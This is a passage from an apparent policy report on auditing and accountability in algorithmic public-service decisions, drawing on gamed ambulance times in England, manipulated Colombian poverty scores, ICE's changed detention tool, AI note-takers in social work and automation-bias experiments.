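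Staff who review every case in full may absorb some of the effects of such a change. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers read 19,545 applications alongside a score. The researchers randomly chose which of two equally accurate models supplied the score. The models disagreed about most applicants, but applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score. However, both models predicted the same thing, so the experiment did not test a new objective. Where a ranked list determines whose files staff open, they also have less chance to notice a family that the new objective has moved down.

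Limits on exceptions would not restrict this change. Giving D a place by override uses one exception and affects one other family. The prompt uses none, because staff who follow the new list are complying with the system, even though A and B both lose their places. A useful limit would have to count the people whose outcome changes. An agency could also watch for a jump in overrides after a new objective takes effect, which would suggest that staff disagree with it, but that count would include families like A only if a worker happened to read their file and object.

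## Gamed results, inputs and rules: ambulances in England, poverty scores in Colombia, detention scores in the United States

An override is visible in the file, but staff can also get the result they want while appearing to comply. They can alter the recorded result, the inputs to a score, or the rule that turns inputs into a recommendation. Researchers have studied an example of the first in English ambulance services, the second in Colombian municipalities and the third in the American immigration agency. In England and Colombia, investigators looked for false numbers. A preference prompt can be biased without falsifying anything, so many of their methods would miss it.

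### Ambulance times at the eight-minute limit

In 1996 the government set English ambulance services a target of reaching 75 percent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening (category A) within eight minutes. Few services managed it. From 2002 the target counted towards their star ratings, a published annual score of zero to three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65 percent of these calls in time got no stars, and its chief executive risked losing their job. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this approach "targets and terror".

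The health service's inspectors, the Commission for Health Improvement, found that staff at one ambulance service had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to bring them under the limit. The inspectors then analysed data from every English ambulance service and found the same practice at about a third.

They did this by counting the calls recorded at each response time. The count normally falls gradually, with some noise, because nothing about traffic or distance changes at exactly eight minutes. At the suspect services, it jumped just before eight minutes and dropped just after. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes the test. The analysts fitted a line to the counts from 7:01 to 8:00, extended it over the next minute, and compared the predicted counts with the recorded ones.

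Suppose a service records 100, 98, 96, 94, 92 and 90 calls in the six ten-second periods before the limit. The line predicts 88, 86, 84, 82, 80 and 78 calls in the six periods after it, or 498 in total. If the service recorded only 300, someone should explain the shortfall of 198 calls.

The explanation may be innocent, as at one service that had a spike at every whole minute because staff entered many times by hand and rounded them. The test also cannot show whether a call belonged in category A or when the clock should have started. Each service decided for itself what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls in category A ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to help meet the target, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

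Bevan and Hood sort gaming into three kinds, drawing on the history of Soviet production targets. Managers may hold back this year so that next year's target does not rise (a ratchet effect). They may let good performance slip towards the target (a threshold effect). Or they may meet the target by neglecting work that isn't measured or distorting the figures (output distortion). One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

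Bevan and Hood also describe four kinds of people who work under targets. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" don't volunteer their failures or manipulate the data. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims, but game the target when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing, like Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. A government that sees only a good reported result cannot tell which kind of person produced it. Honest staff may also learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming.

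### How much of the improvement was real

The ambulance target also improved the service. In the year to March 2001, 3 of 32 services met it. Four years later, 26 of 31 did, and the worst result had risen from 42 to 68 percent. Bevan and Hamblin report that corrections would have improved a service's figures by at most 6 percent, while figures had risen by up to 20 percent since 1999. London rose from 40 to 75 percent after its planning and management improved.

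Comparisons with other parts of the United Kingdom support this. Wales had the same target without the star ratings, and its ambulance service never met it. The Welsh government lowered the target to 65 percent and then to 60, and the service missed those too. Scotland and Northern Ireland also stayed below 60 percent.

But English services hardly increased the share of less urgent calls they reached within eight minutes, and the ratings set no such target for those calls. The 6 percent estimate also covers only altered times, not any gain from reclassifying calls or starting the clock late. The target probably helped ambulances reach more emergencies quickly, though fewer than the official figures suggest.

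Nobody systematically checked the data, although much of it came from the organisations that the government was rating. Bevan and Hood call this an "audit hole". Independent figures, where they existed, could differ sharply from the official ones. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments, but in a survey only 77 percent of patients said they had.

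Finding the altered times did not stop the practice either. In 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the health service's fraud investigators, an audit found that 6 of 31 ambulance services had misrecorded response times. A later audit of the Wiltshire service found that control-room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectors had named Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, but this brought no consequences strong enough to end the practice.

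The health service eventually redesigned the target. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that a review team shortened the limit to seven minutes and changed the rules so that the clock stopped only when the right vehicle arrived.

### Poverty scores below the line in Colombia

In Colombia, officials could alter families' poverty scores. From 1994 to 2003, municipalities interviewed poor households for a national register called SISBEN. A formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education, income and family members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns, a score of 47 or less qualified a family for subsidised health insurance and, later, for other programmes. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, but each municipality chose when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself.

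Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the records of about 18 million people in urban Colombia. Until 1997, the number of interviews rose before mayoral elections. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, so more interviews could win votes. Sometime after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula. From 1998, far more scores fell just below 47 than just above it, and this gap grew until 2003. In the 2011 journal version, Camacho and Conover describe the timing of the interviews as strategic and the altered scores as corrupt.

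A break in the distribution doesn't show how it came about, so they recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most of the scores matched, so in most places nobody had simply typed in a lower score, and any false information was in the answers themselves. But four municipalities had recorded whole-number scores that the formula could not produce, and all of those scores were below the line.

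Next, Camacho and Conover searched for families in the same municipality and month with identical results on all four parts of the score. One municipality had supposedly interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, and all of them scored 31. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker appeared on all the records. Across the country, they found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent fell below the line, compared with about half of the people in a national household survey.

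They also considered innocent explanations. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the scores these produce do not bunch at 47. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no break at the line, which counts against the explanation that a recession in 1999 had made more people poor. Municipalities had also not simply moved on to poorer neighbourhoods.

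About three million people had their scores changed, by the researchers' rough estimate. That is equal to a third of the number who should have qualified, and the cost was about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. Some of those who gained may have been in need, since the formula could be wrong about them, but the money could have gone to poorer families instead.

Camacho and Conover link the manipulation to local politics with a model of a mayor seeking votes. The share p of ineligible people whose scores the mayor lowers is

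p = k × R × b × (1 − F) / c

where R is the value of holding office, b is the value of the benefits to a voter, F is the share of people who already qualify, and c reflects the cost of cheating, including the risk of getting caught. The factor k is larger where elections are closer. Giving officials the formula reduced c, because they no longer had to guess which answers would qualify a family.

The election results fit the model. In the six months before an election, the break at 47 was 0.18 standard deviations larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been one standard deviation closer. This link did not appear outside those months. The break was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, which suggests that local scrutiny helped, although these associations were weak. Colombian mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they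 could still help their party or run again later.

For the second register, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire, kept the formula secret, and restricted interviews before elections in certain municipalities.

### When caseworkers adjust inputs to help a family

People who alter inputs may be trying to correct a mistake. In a review of research on child welfare, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study by Saxena and colleagues (2021) of American caseworkers who knew the limitations of a scoring tool and adjusted its inputs when they thought its output was wrong. These caseworkers do not fit neatly into any of Bevan and Hood's four types, because they share the agency's wider aim of helping children but do not trust the tool to serve it.

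The Colombian methods could reveal this conduct if enough caseworkers did it near a cut-off, but would not reveal the motive. An auditor would have to compare the inputs with the family's records and then ask the caseworker about any difference.

Even a well-meant false input does damage, because it stays in the family's file, where another official may rely on it, and hides the fault in the tool. An override would be better on both counts. A prompt could be too, since it would let a caseworker who thinks the tool ignores something important say so openly, without entering anything false.

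### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains people facing deportation, changed a rule. Since 2013, its officers nationwide have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment. It rates each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high, and combines the two ratings into a recommendation. At first, it could recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of release on bond, release, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. Officers could disagree in writing, and a supervisor made the final decision. When the law does not require ICE to detain someone, officials must judge the case individually.

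Reformers hoped the tool would reduce detention, but many officers wanted it stricter. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million assessments from between 2012 and 2016. Officers disagreed with about 30 percent of recommendations soon after the tool's introduction, and more often when it rated someone low-risk. The agency used 19 versions of the tool in those years, and Koulish and Calvo found that officials edited it partly to reduce disagreement.

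*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes how officials changed the scores for certain crimes and the thresholds between risk levels, so that some people previously rated a low danger were now rated a moderate one. Officials also left supervisors to decide more combinations of ratings. Supervisors were instructed in training materials to override the tool when it conflicted with local detention policy, so an override did not necessarily mean that the tool had misjudged a person's risk.

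| Date | Main change to the tool | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2014 | Stricter scoring, and more decisions left to supervisors | Supervisors often overrode the recommendations |
| February 2015 | No more recommendations of bond | New enforcement priorities |
| June 2017 | No more recommendations of release | An executive order on immigration |

The published version of *The Human Factor* reports that when officers disagreed with low-risk ratings much more often than with high-risk ones, later versions of the tool scored people more harshly. Overrides were supposed to let staff correct the tool, but officials also used them to judge what staff would accept. An agency can reduce its override rate this way without finding out whether the staff or the tool had been right.

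The 2017 change is harder to attribute to staff. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports that officers in New York began to reject more release recommendations in February, four months before the change. The officers may have influenced the new rule, or the change of president in January may have led to both the rejections and the rule. The department said it had removed the option in order to match the new president's executive order.

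Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimated the effect of the rule change by comparing decisions just before and after it. The mix of people ICE arrests and the strictness of its officers tend to shift over months, so a sudden change in decisions when the new rule began was probably caused by the rule. Releases fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. Officers could still release people, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

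This is better evidence than a figure the press reported at the time. In 2017, ICE detained more than 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history, three times as many as the year before. But the agency was also bringing many more low-risk people into custody, so the tool was not the only cause.

Hausman's results also show that monitoring overrides can fail to reveal a bad rule. After the change, officers followed the tool's detention recommendations at only a slightly lower rate than before. A manager who looked only at that rate would have seen little sign of trouble, even though releases had halved. *Risk Assessment as Policy* notes that the software also referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, so fewer cases reached them without a recommendation.

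### How the changes became public

Detainees could not easily discover any of this. They could ask an immigration judge to review their detention, but neither they nor the judge could see the tool's recommendation. The tool also wrongly treated some people accused of domestic violence as if the law required ICE to detain them. ICE officially notified those people that no judge could review their detention, so they had to insist on a hearing anyway.

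Academics and lawyers obtained the scoring rules through freedom-of-information law. Evans, Koulish and colleagues requested them in 2014, and the Department of Homeland Security replied that it had "no records responsive". They sued in 2016 and settled in January 2017, the day before the new president took office. The department eventually released the rules, a history of the changes, and training manuals. The researchers had also asked for evidence that the risk factors predicted anything, but received none.

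Reuters revealed in 2018 that the release option had been removed, and the department confirmed it in a statement that Defense One (2018) published. An ICE spokesman, cited in a filing in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, correctly said that staff could override the tool, but Hausman's results show how much the default mattered.

In July 2018 the New York Civil Liberties Union requested records of the change and its effects. The resulting data covered more than 33,000 cases and showed that the bond option had disappeared in 2015, as The Intercept (2020) reported. An ICE spokesman had said that the tool "can still make recommendations on bond eligibility", according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. Outsiders could not have checked that statement without the records.

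### Detecting a biased goal in a prompt

The ICE case is the closest of the three to a preference prompt because officials changed the rule without falsifying any information about a detainee. However, managers rather than frontline workers made the change.

Suppose the town with six families judges its caseworkers by how many cases they close within a month. One caseworker types the goal "give priority to families whose cases we can close quickly". The goal sounds efficient and the caseworker's figures improve, but families with complicated problems wait longer. Every number is accurate, but this is still what Bevan and Hood call output distortion. Most of the methods that exposed the earlier examples would not detect it.

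| Method | What it revealed | Would it detect the biased prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a break at a limit | Altered ambulance times and poverty scores | No, because nobody has moved a case across a limit |
| Recalculate the scores | Impossible scores in Colombia | Only if the auditor uses the approved objective |
| Search for repeated answers | 45,000 people with the same score | No, because the answers are genuine |
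| Compare with an independent survey | Longer hospital waits than the official figures | No, unless the survey also measures unmet need |
| Compare decisions before and after a change | Fewer releases from detention | Yes, with enough cases |
| Obtain the rules and their history | ICE's altered scores and missing options | Yes, if someone reads and questions the goal |
| Listen to whistle-blowers | Misrecorded ambulance times | Yes, if colleagues can see the prompt |

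Comparing decisions before and after a change works for a national agency but rarely for one caseworker. An auditor needs about 430 decisions before the change and 430 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. A town that considers six families a month would need almost six years of decisions on each side.

Recalculating the list is much faster. An auditor can run the same families through the approved objective and the caseworker's version and see who gained or lost a place. This takes no statistics and works for a single prompt, provided the town keeps the approved objective and the data as they stood that day. It would reveal any change to the objective that affected who got a place, including one a supervisor would have approved, so somebody still has to judge whether the caseworker's goal was acceptable.

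An auditor could also check whether the people who write prompts tend to benefit from them, much as Camacho and Conover looked for repeated answers. Suppose caseworkers write 60 prompts, each when one of their own clients is among six families competing for two places. If the prompts made no difference to their own clients' chances, those clients would get about 20 places. The chance of their getting 30 or more would be less than 1 percent. Such a result would justify asking the caseworkers to explain, but it would not prove favouritism, because they may write prompts only when they know that a client is in serious need.

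Under Camacho and Conover's model, cheating becomes more common as it gets easier. A caseworker with permission to write prompts has no software to get around and no figures to fake, so most of the difficulty disappears. Random checks would restore some of it. Bevan and Hood recommend some randomness in monitoring, as well as surprise visits, because staff find it harder to prepare for checks they can't predict.

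The Colombian and American cases seem to support opposite conclusions about secrecy. Officials in Colombia gamed the formula once they knew it, while ICE's secrecy kept judges and detainees from questioning a harmful rule. Secrecy would do little about biased prompts, because the person with the motive to cheat also writes the rule. The town therefore has more to gain from publishing each change of objective, with clients' details removed, on the day it takes effect. Publication would make it easier for other staff to adjust a family's answers to suit the new rule, so the town would also have to check a sample of families' answers against independent records.

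## Case records and AI note-takers in social work and health care: what an audit trail captures

An auditor can rerun a list, or question a caseworker months later, only if someone kept a good record at the time. Children's services in England once tried to record almost every step social workers took, but the files were much less reliable than they looked.

### A record written for inspectors

The Integrated Children's System was national software from the 2000s, intended to make child protection safer. It led social workers through fixed steps for each child and kept a permanent record for auditors. Staff had one day to decide how to respond to a referral. If they decided on an initial assessment, they had seven days to finish it, including seeing the child. The assessment form was typically ten pages long, with more than twenty boxes for free text.

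*The Chiasmus of Design*, by Wastell, White and Broadhurst, reports that staff at all five study sites, which were local authorities in England and Wales, filled in the front of the form, about the referral, and the back, about the outcome, but skipped the middle, which was about the child. Staff called this "front and back-ing". From 2007, the research team spent about 240 days observing 15 assessment teams across the five sites, and held 60 formal interviews and 10 focus groups.

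Much of the remaining text was copied and pasted. One social worker admitted that when a case was likely to close anyway, they wrote about "the children" in general so that the same account would fit every sibling's file. In the busiest teams, students wrote up cases they knew nothing about. The researchers read the records of 65 children at one site and found it very hard to form a picture of a child or a family.

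Some entries were true but misleading. One question on the form was whether the child had been seen. A manager pointed out to a social worker that the question didn't specify by whom, so the answer could be "yes" if a teacher had seen the child. The social worker wondered what the point of an assessment was in that case.

Staff made other false entries for good reasons. When seven days were too few to be confident that a child was safe, some teams logged the assessment as complete but kept the case open while they gathered more information. Anyone checking the figures would see that the team had met its target. Staff who recorded a delay honestly had no good way to explain it. In the magazine *Community Care*, White quotes a team manager who complained that if parents refused access to a child, the system had no box for recording this, and the authority appeared to be late.

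The software also locked each entry after 24 hours, and staff then needed special permission to correct it. A lock stops people from rewriting a file after a child has come to harm, but here it also preserved mistakes. Staff might ask for permission if they had put a note in the wrong child's file, but improving an unclear sentence was too much trouble.

The files also left out some of the rules that staff were using. The researchers heard that staff routinely took no further action on referrals about children over 13, because teenagers "must have lived with these concerns for a long time". Each teenager's file would show the decision to take no further action, but only someone who compared many files or asked the staff would discover that teenagers had a lower priority. Busy teams also tended to treat anonymous reports as malicious, although the inquiry into the death of Victoria Climbié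 had already criticised that assumption. A family friend who wanted to remain anonymous had twice reported concerns about Victoria.

Wastell and colleagues call their own tone "designedly polemical", and they concentrated on teams under pressure. Teams with fewer referrals and more staff relied less on risky shortcuts. The study is strong evidence that such shortcuts were widespread, but it did not measure how often each one led to a wrong decision, so it shows little about how much harm they did. In a later paper from the project, *Performing 'initial assessment'* (2010), Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues blamed the rigid deadlines and excessive audit requirements more than the people who worked around them.

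The government commissioned a review of child protection in June 2010, led by Eileen Munro of the London School of Economics. According to the British Association of Social Workers' summary, *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, the final report proposed moving from an "over-bureaucratised" system focused on compliance to one that valued professional expertise. The software had changed by then, but Munro concluded that social workers still needed new systems and should help to design them. Digital Health's *Munro review calls for new ICT systems* (2011) adds that these systems were meant to support a "narrative" of the child's involvement with services.

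A narrative can explain why staff changed their minds about a family, which is hard to do in twenty separate boxes. But a narrative takes time to write. Local Government Lawyer's *Munro criticises 'tickbox' child protection regime, but recommends retention of inspections* quotes research by the Local Government Association, which found that social workers doing a first assessment were already spending 87 percent of their time on paperwork and recording, and 13 percent with the family.

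### When AI drafts the record

Software that writes the narrative is an attractive answer to this problem. A social worker records a conversation on a phone or laptop, and an AI tool transcribes it and drafts a summary in the council's template. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article by a director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025.

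For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* project, researchers conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The resulting report, *Scribe and Prejudice?*, came out in February 2026. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Several said they could pay more attention to people because they no longer had to take notes.

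The tools also made serious errors. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker whose draft mentioned suicidal thoughts that the client had never expressed. The worker noticed and removed the passage. Other errors got through, including wrong names and, in a child's file, a conversation about somebody's cat.

The tools are designed so that nothing moves forward until a worker has signed off the draft, according to an account of the report by CASCAIDr (2026), a British advice organisation. Everyone agreed on this safeguard in principle, but the interviewees had very different ideas of what it involved. Some spent an hour checking the draft, while others skimmed it in a couple of minutes and pasted it into the case system.

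Suppose a social worker takes an hour to write a record by hand. Skimming an AI draft for two minutes saves 58 minutes and checking it for an hour saves nothing, but both leave the same signature on the file. Councils mostly measured time saved, so skimming would also look better in the evaluation. One manager wanted to find out whether the tool would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one.

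None of the interviewees believed their own records contained errors, but some had seen errors in colleagues' work. The sample is too small to show how common errors are, and the study did not compare AI drafts with handwritten records, which had plenty of faults in the Integrated Children's System. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, might produce records at least as good as a stretched social worker's own notes.

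### Who answers for an invented sentence

The report found that social workers "assume full responsibility for AI transcription tools", as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. This is reasonable for an error that a quick reading would catch, such as a wrong name, but less so for a fault that no single document reveals, such as Parker's example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries. A social worker who reads one summary at a time would probably never notice that bias, but a supplier or council could test for it across thousands.

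The interviewees' employers had given them little guidance on these questions. Some councils banned the tools for statutory work such as formal assessments, and others encouraged this use as long as the worker checked the draft and the person had consented. The Institute asked for guidance that makes clear who is accountable beyond the individual worker. Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* reports a debate about whether detailed guidance from regulators would contradict the principle of holding social workers accountable. Such guidance need not contradict it, because a rule that sets a minimum check would give a forum a definite standard to hold a worker to.

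Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, requires staff to edit every AI note before they copy it into the case system. First-line managers also check that records are personal to the child and do not look AI-written. These steps should catch careless pasting, but they could also remove the only clue a later reader has that AI wrote the text, because social workers say they can recognise it by its formal, clinical language. The Institute recommended clearly marking every AI-generated record, which would be more dependable.

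Such a mark would matter in court. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning that social workers' use of the tools was "impacting the integrity of written documents". A judge who knows that AI drafted a passage can ask what the client actually said, but answering requires the recording or the transcript. The tools create a summary from a temporary transcript, and once the council or supplier has deleted that transcript, nobody can establish whether a disputed sentence came from the client or the software.

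Health services have similar problems. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI note-takers got the names of drugs and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 of these tools are in use and none is regulated as a medical device. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) adds that the medicines regulator had decided against classifying them as medical devices, which leaves no England-wide check on their safety. Patients often spotted the errors, because they could compare the record with what they remembered of the appointment, provided that someone let them see it.

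### What carers thought of the checks

Many carers want that opportunity too. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,127 carers in England and analyses the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Each carer read about a social worker visiting Alex, an imaginary person with mobility problems, to assess what support Alex needed. The researchers randomly varied how the social worker took notes: typing them, checking and correcting an AI summary, or using the AI summary without checking it against the recording.

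The carers then rated nine aspects of the process. The table gives the average ratings for five of them, on a scale with a midpoint of 3:

| Statement about the process | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| It provided enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| It was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| It gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
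| It treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| It respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

The check made a large difference to every rating in the table. With the check, carers rated the AI version about as highly as typed notes on the first three statements, and the remaining differences there could be due to chance. They still thought the AI version was worse for privacy and for treating Alex as a person, and it isn't clear that a more careful check would change that.

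These ratings measure how fair the process seemed, not how accurate the summary was. The carers also judged an ideal check, in which the social worker reviewed the summary "to ensure it accurately reflected what was discussed". A two-minute skim would be less thorough than that. A council that relies on public support for checked summaries therefore has to make sure that its checks resemble the one in the survey.

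In written comments, some carers said the person being assessed should receive the summary and be able to correct it. Others were happy for the social worker to handle everything, and a minority rejected AI in social care altogether. The sample does not represent the general public, but it includes people who know the system well, since about half cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment.

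### When staff choose what gets recorded

Workers may also use their discretion over when to switch a recorder on. Maschke (2026), in *Discretion in Fidelity Practice*, studied an American child welfare charity whose federal funding depends on showing that it delivers motivational interviewing, a counselling method, as designed. The charity uses an AI tool that records sessions and reports how closely each worker follows the method. Maschke interviewed 25 frontline workers and 15 managers and observed the charity for more than 120 hours.

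The workers chose which sessions to record for different reasons. Some picked "chatty" clients, who would give the tool plenty to assess. Others picked sessions that were unlikely to get very personal, to protect the client. Still others recorded whoever was there when a deadline approached. Most saw the tool as another administrative requirement, and many felt unsafe using it.

The findings are preliminary and come from one charity. But if they hold, the reports could describe every recorded session accurately and still give a false picture of the charity's work, because the recorded sessions were not a random sample. Choosing sessions to protect clients' privacy would distort the picture as much as choosing them to make the worker look good.

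Staff have reason to wonder what their employer will do with such records. In Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds*, a social worker recalls managers presenting a case management system as a way to reduce paperwork, then later using it to monitor staff. An agency that wants honest entries should therefore decide in advance who may read them and why, and tell staff.

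### What to record when an objective changes

Suppose the town with six families now records every change to its ranking system's objective. The table shows what the record could contain for the caseworker's prompt about children's needs. For each item, the last column gives a question it would let a forum ask.

| Item | Entry for this change | Question for a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Words typed | "Children's needs should count for more" | Did the caseworker have the authority to ask for this? |
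| Settings produced | Housing 1, children 3 (previously 3 and 1) | Do the weights match the words? |
| Model version | The language model used that day and its standing instructions | Did an update or an older instruction affect the weights? |
| Predicted effects by group | Places for families with a housing risk of 8 or more fall from two to none | Who saw this before the change, and why did they accept it? |
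| Approver | The supervisor's name, the time, and the material they opened | Could this person set priorities, and what did they check? |
| Period in force | Dates and times of the start and end | Which decisions does the change explain, and why did it last so long? |
| People affected | D and F gain places, and A and B lose them | Has anyone told A and B, and can they appeal? |

Chat logs like those in *GovChat* capture the first item, the caseworker's words, but those words alone would not explain why B lost its place. A milder weighting would have fitted the same sentence and kept B where it was. The caseworker can answer for what they wrote, but whoever built or approved the tool has to explain the weights it used.

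An investigator who knows the model version can test the model again but may not get the original answer, as the repeated runs in St. Louis showed. The town therefore has to keep the original settings, any rejected alternatives and that day's data on the families, for the same reason that a court may need the transcript behind a summary.

Staff are most likely to leave out the list of people affected, because it is about families they may never have met. It is also the item that could lead someone other than staff to complain. Family A could not find the problem in its own file, as a patient can spot a wrong diagnosis, because the file contains no error. The town would have to tell the family that the objective had changed and that they would otherwise have had a place.

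Software can capture almost all of this without anyone filling in a form. That is a good reason to use it, because staff using the Integrated Children's System left long forms half empty and pasted the same text into different files. The caseworker's reason for the change is the only part software cannot supply, so the town should ask for it in a short free-text box. Making the box compulsory would not make the answers informative, but a supervisor could help by reading each reason before approving the change and sending back empty phrases such as "needs of the service".

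The town should also keep the original entry unchanged and let staff add dated corrections beneath it. This avoids the 24-hour lock's worst effect, because a caseworker can fix a mistake without special permission, and an investigator can still see what the entry said when the change took effect.

If the record covers only changes to the objective, a caseworker who expects questions about a prompt could raise family D's housing risk instead. The record therefore also has to cover edits to the families' scores. Otherwise, staff will have the same sort of choice that Maschke's workers had about which sessions to record.

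### What no log can show

Even a complete log would not show what the caseworker was thinking. It would contain the same sentence, "children's needs should count for more", whether the caseworker wrote it from years of experience or from a wish to help D. A forum can look for a pattern in the caseworker's other prompts and ask about it, but it has to decide whether to believe the answer.

A log also can't prove that the approver understood the change. "Approved" could mean as little as "yes" did on the form that asked whether someone had seen the child. A record of which files the supervisor opened, and for how long, is better evidence, but the supervisor may have left a file open without reading it.

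The log also cannot settle whether children's needs should outrank housing, which remains a decision for someone with authority over the town's priorities.

Finally, the list of people affected includes only those the system ranked. If a busy clerk stops entering applications from families with teenagers, the software has no scores for those families and leaves them off the list. The ethnographers learned from staff how teams treated referrals about teenagers.

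## Experiments on officials who must justify how they use AI advice

A log changes what staff do only if they expect someone to question them about it. Psychologists have studied this expectation for decades, usually by telling some people, but not others, that they will have to explain their decisions. Accountability often makes people more careful with automated advice. But the effect depends on what people are held accountable for, and some kinds of accountability make judgement worse.

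### Two ways to misuse advice

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias, the habit of relying too readily on automated aids. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka's team had 80 students fly simulated flights and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid gave wrong advice on another six events, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

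The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when it was right 94 percent of the time. Those with the aid handled 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it. Similarly, caseworkers in Los Angeles gave better answers on average with the chatbot, but worse ones when it was wrong.

Omission errors are the greater worry after an objective changes, because staff may never open the file of a family that has moved down the list.

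Researchers in the Netherlands tested for both automation bias and selective adherence, which means accepting advice only when it fits a stereotype. They gave citizens a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction made no significant difference.

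When the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they found neither tendency. But the test came soon after a scandal in which the tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

These results are compatible with Skitka's. The Dutch experiments compared an algorithm with an expert, so they could not detect people who trust both too much. Skitka instead compared people with and without an aid. The Dutch participants also judged an invented teacher, with no queue of other cases waiting. De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose field data showed screeners catching many wrong scores, cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance.

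In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Officers who respond this way may reject faulty advice, but a fair system could not correct their biases. A caseworker who has written the system's goal is in an even weaker position, because the ranking already reflects the caseworker's own view and will probably look right.

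### Whether accountability reduces the errors

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) added accountability to the flight task and found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but accountability eliminated the difference.

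Professionals responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, so it may only mean that careful pilots feel more accountable. Still, the results suggest that an agency cannot make people feel accountable just by announcing a duty to explain.

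In another of Skitka's experiments, students working in pairs were as likely as those working alone to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. The partners watched the same display, much as a supervisor who signs off a list may look only at the screen the caseworker saw. This is a further reason to give the supervisor different material from the caseworker's.

Simulators are good for measuring these errors because the experimenter knows the correct response to every event. In a real caseload, nobody may ever learn whether a family should have ranked third or fifth, so staff get much less practice at recognising bad advice.

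### Answering for the process or for the outcome

People can be accountable for how they make decisions (process accountability) or for the results of those decisions (outcome accountability). A caseworker under process accountability has to explain what they considered and why, while one under outcome accountability is judged only on the results for families.

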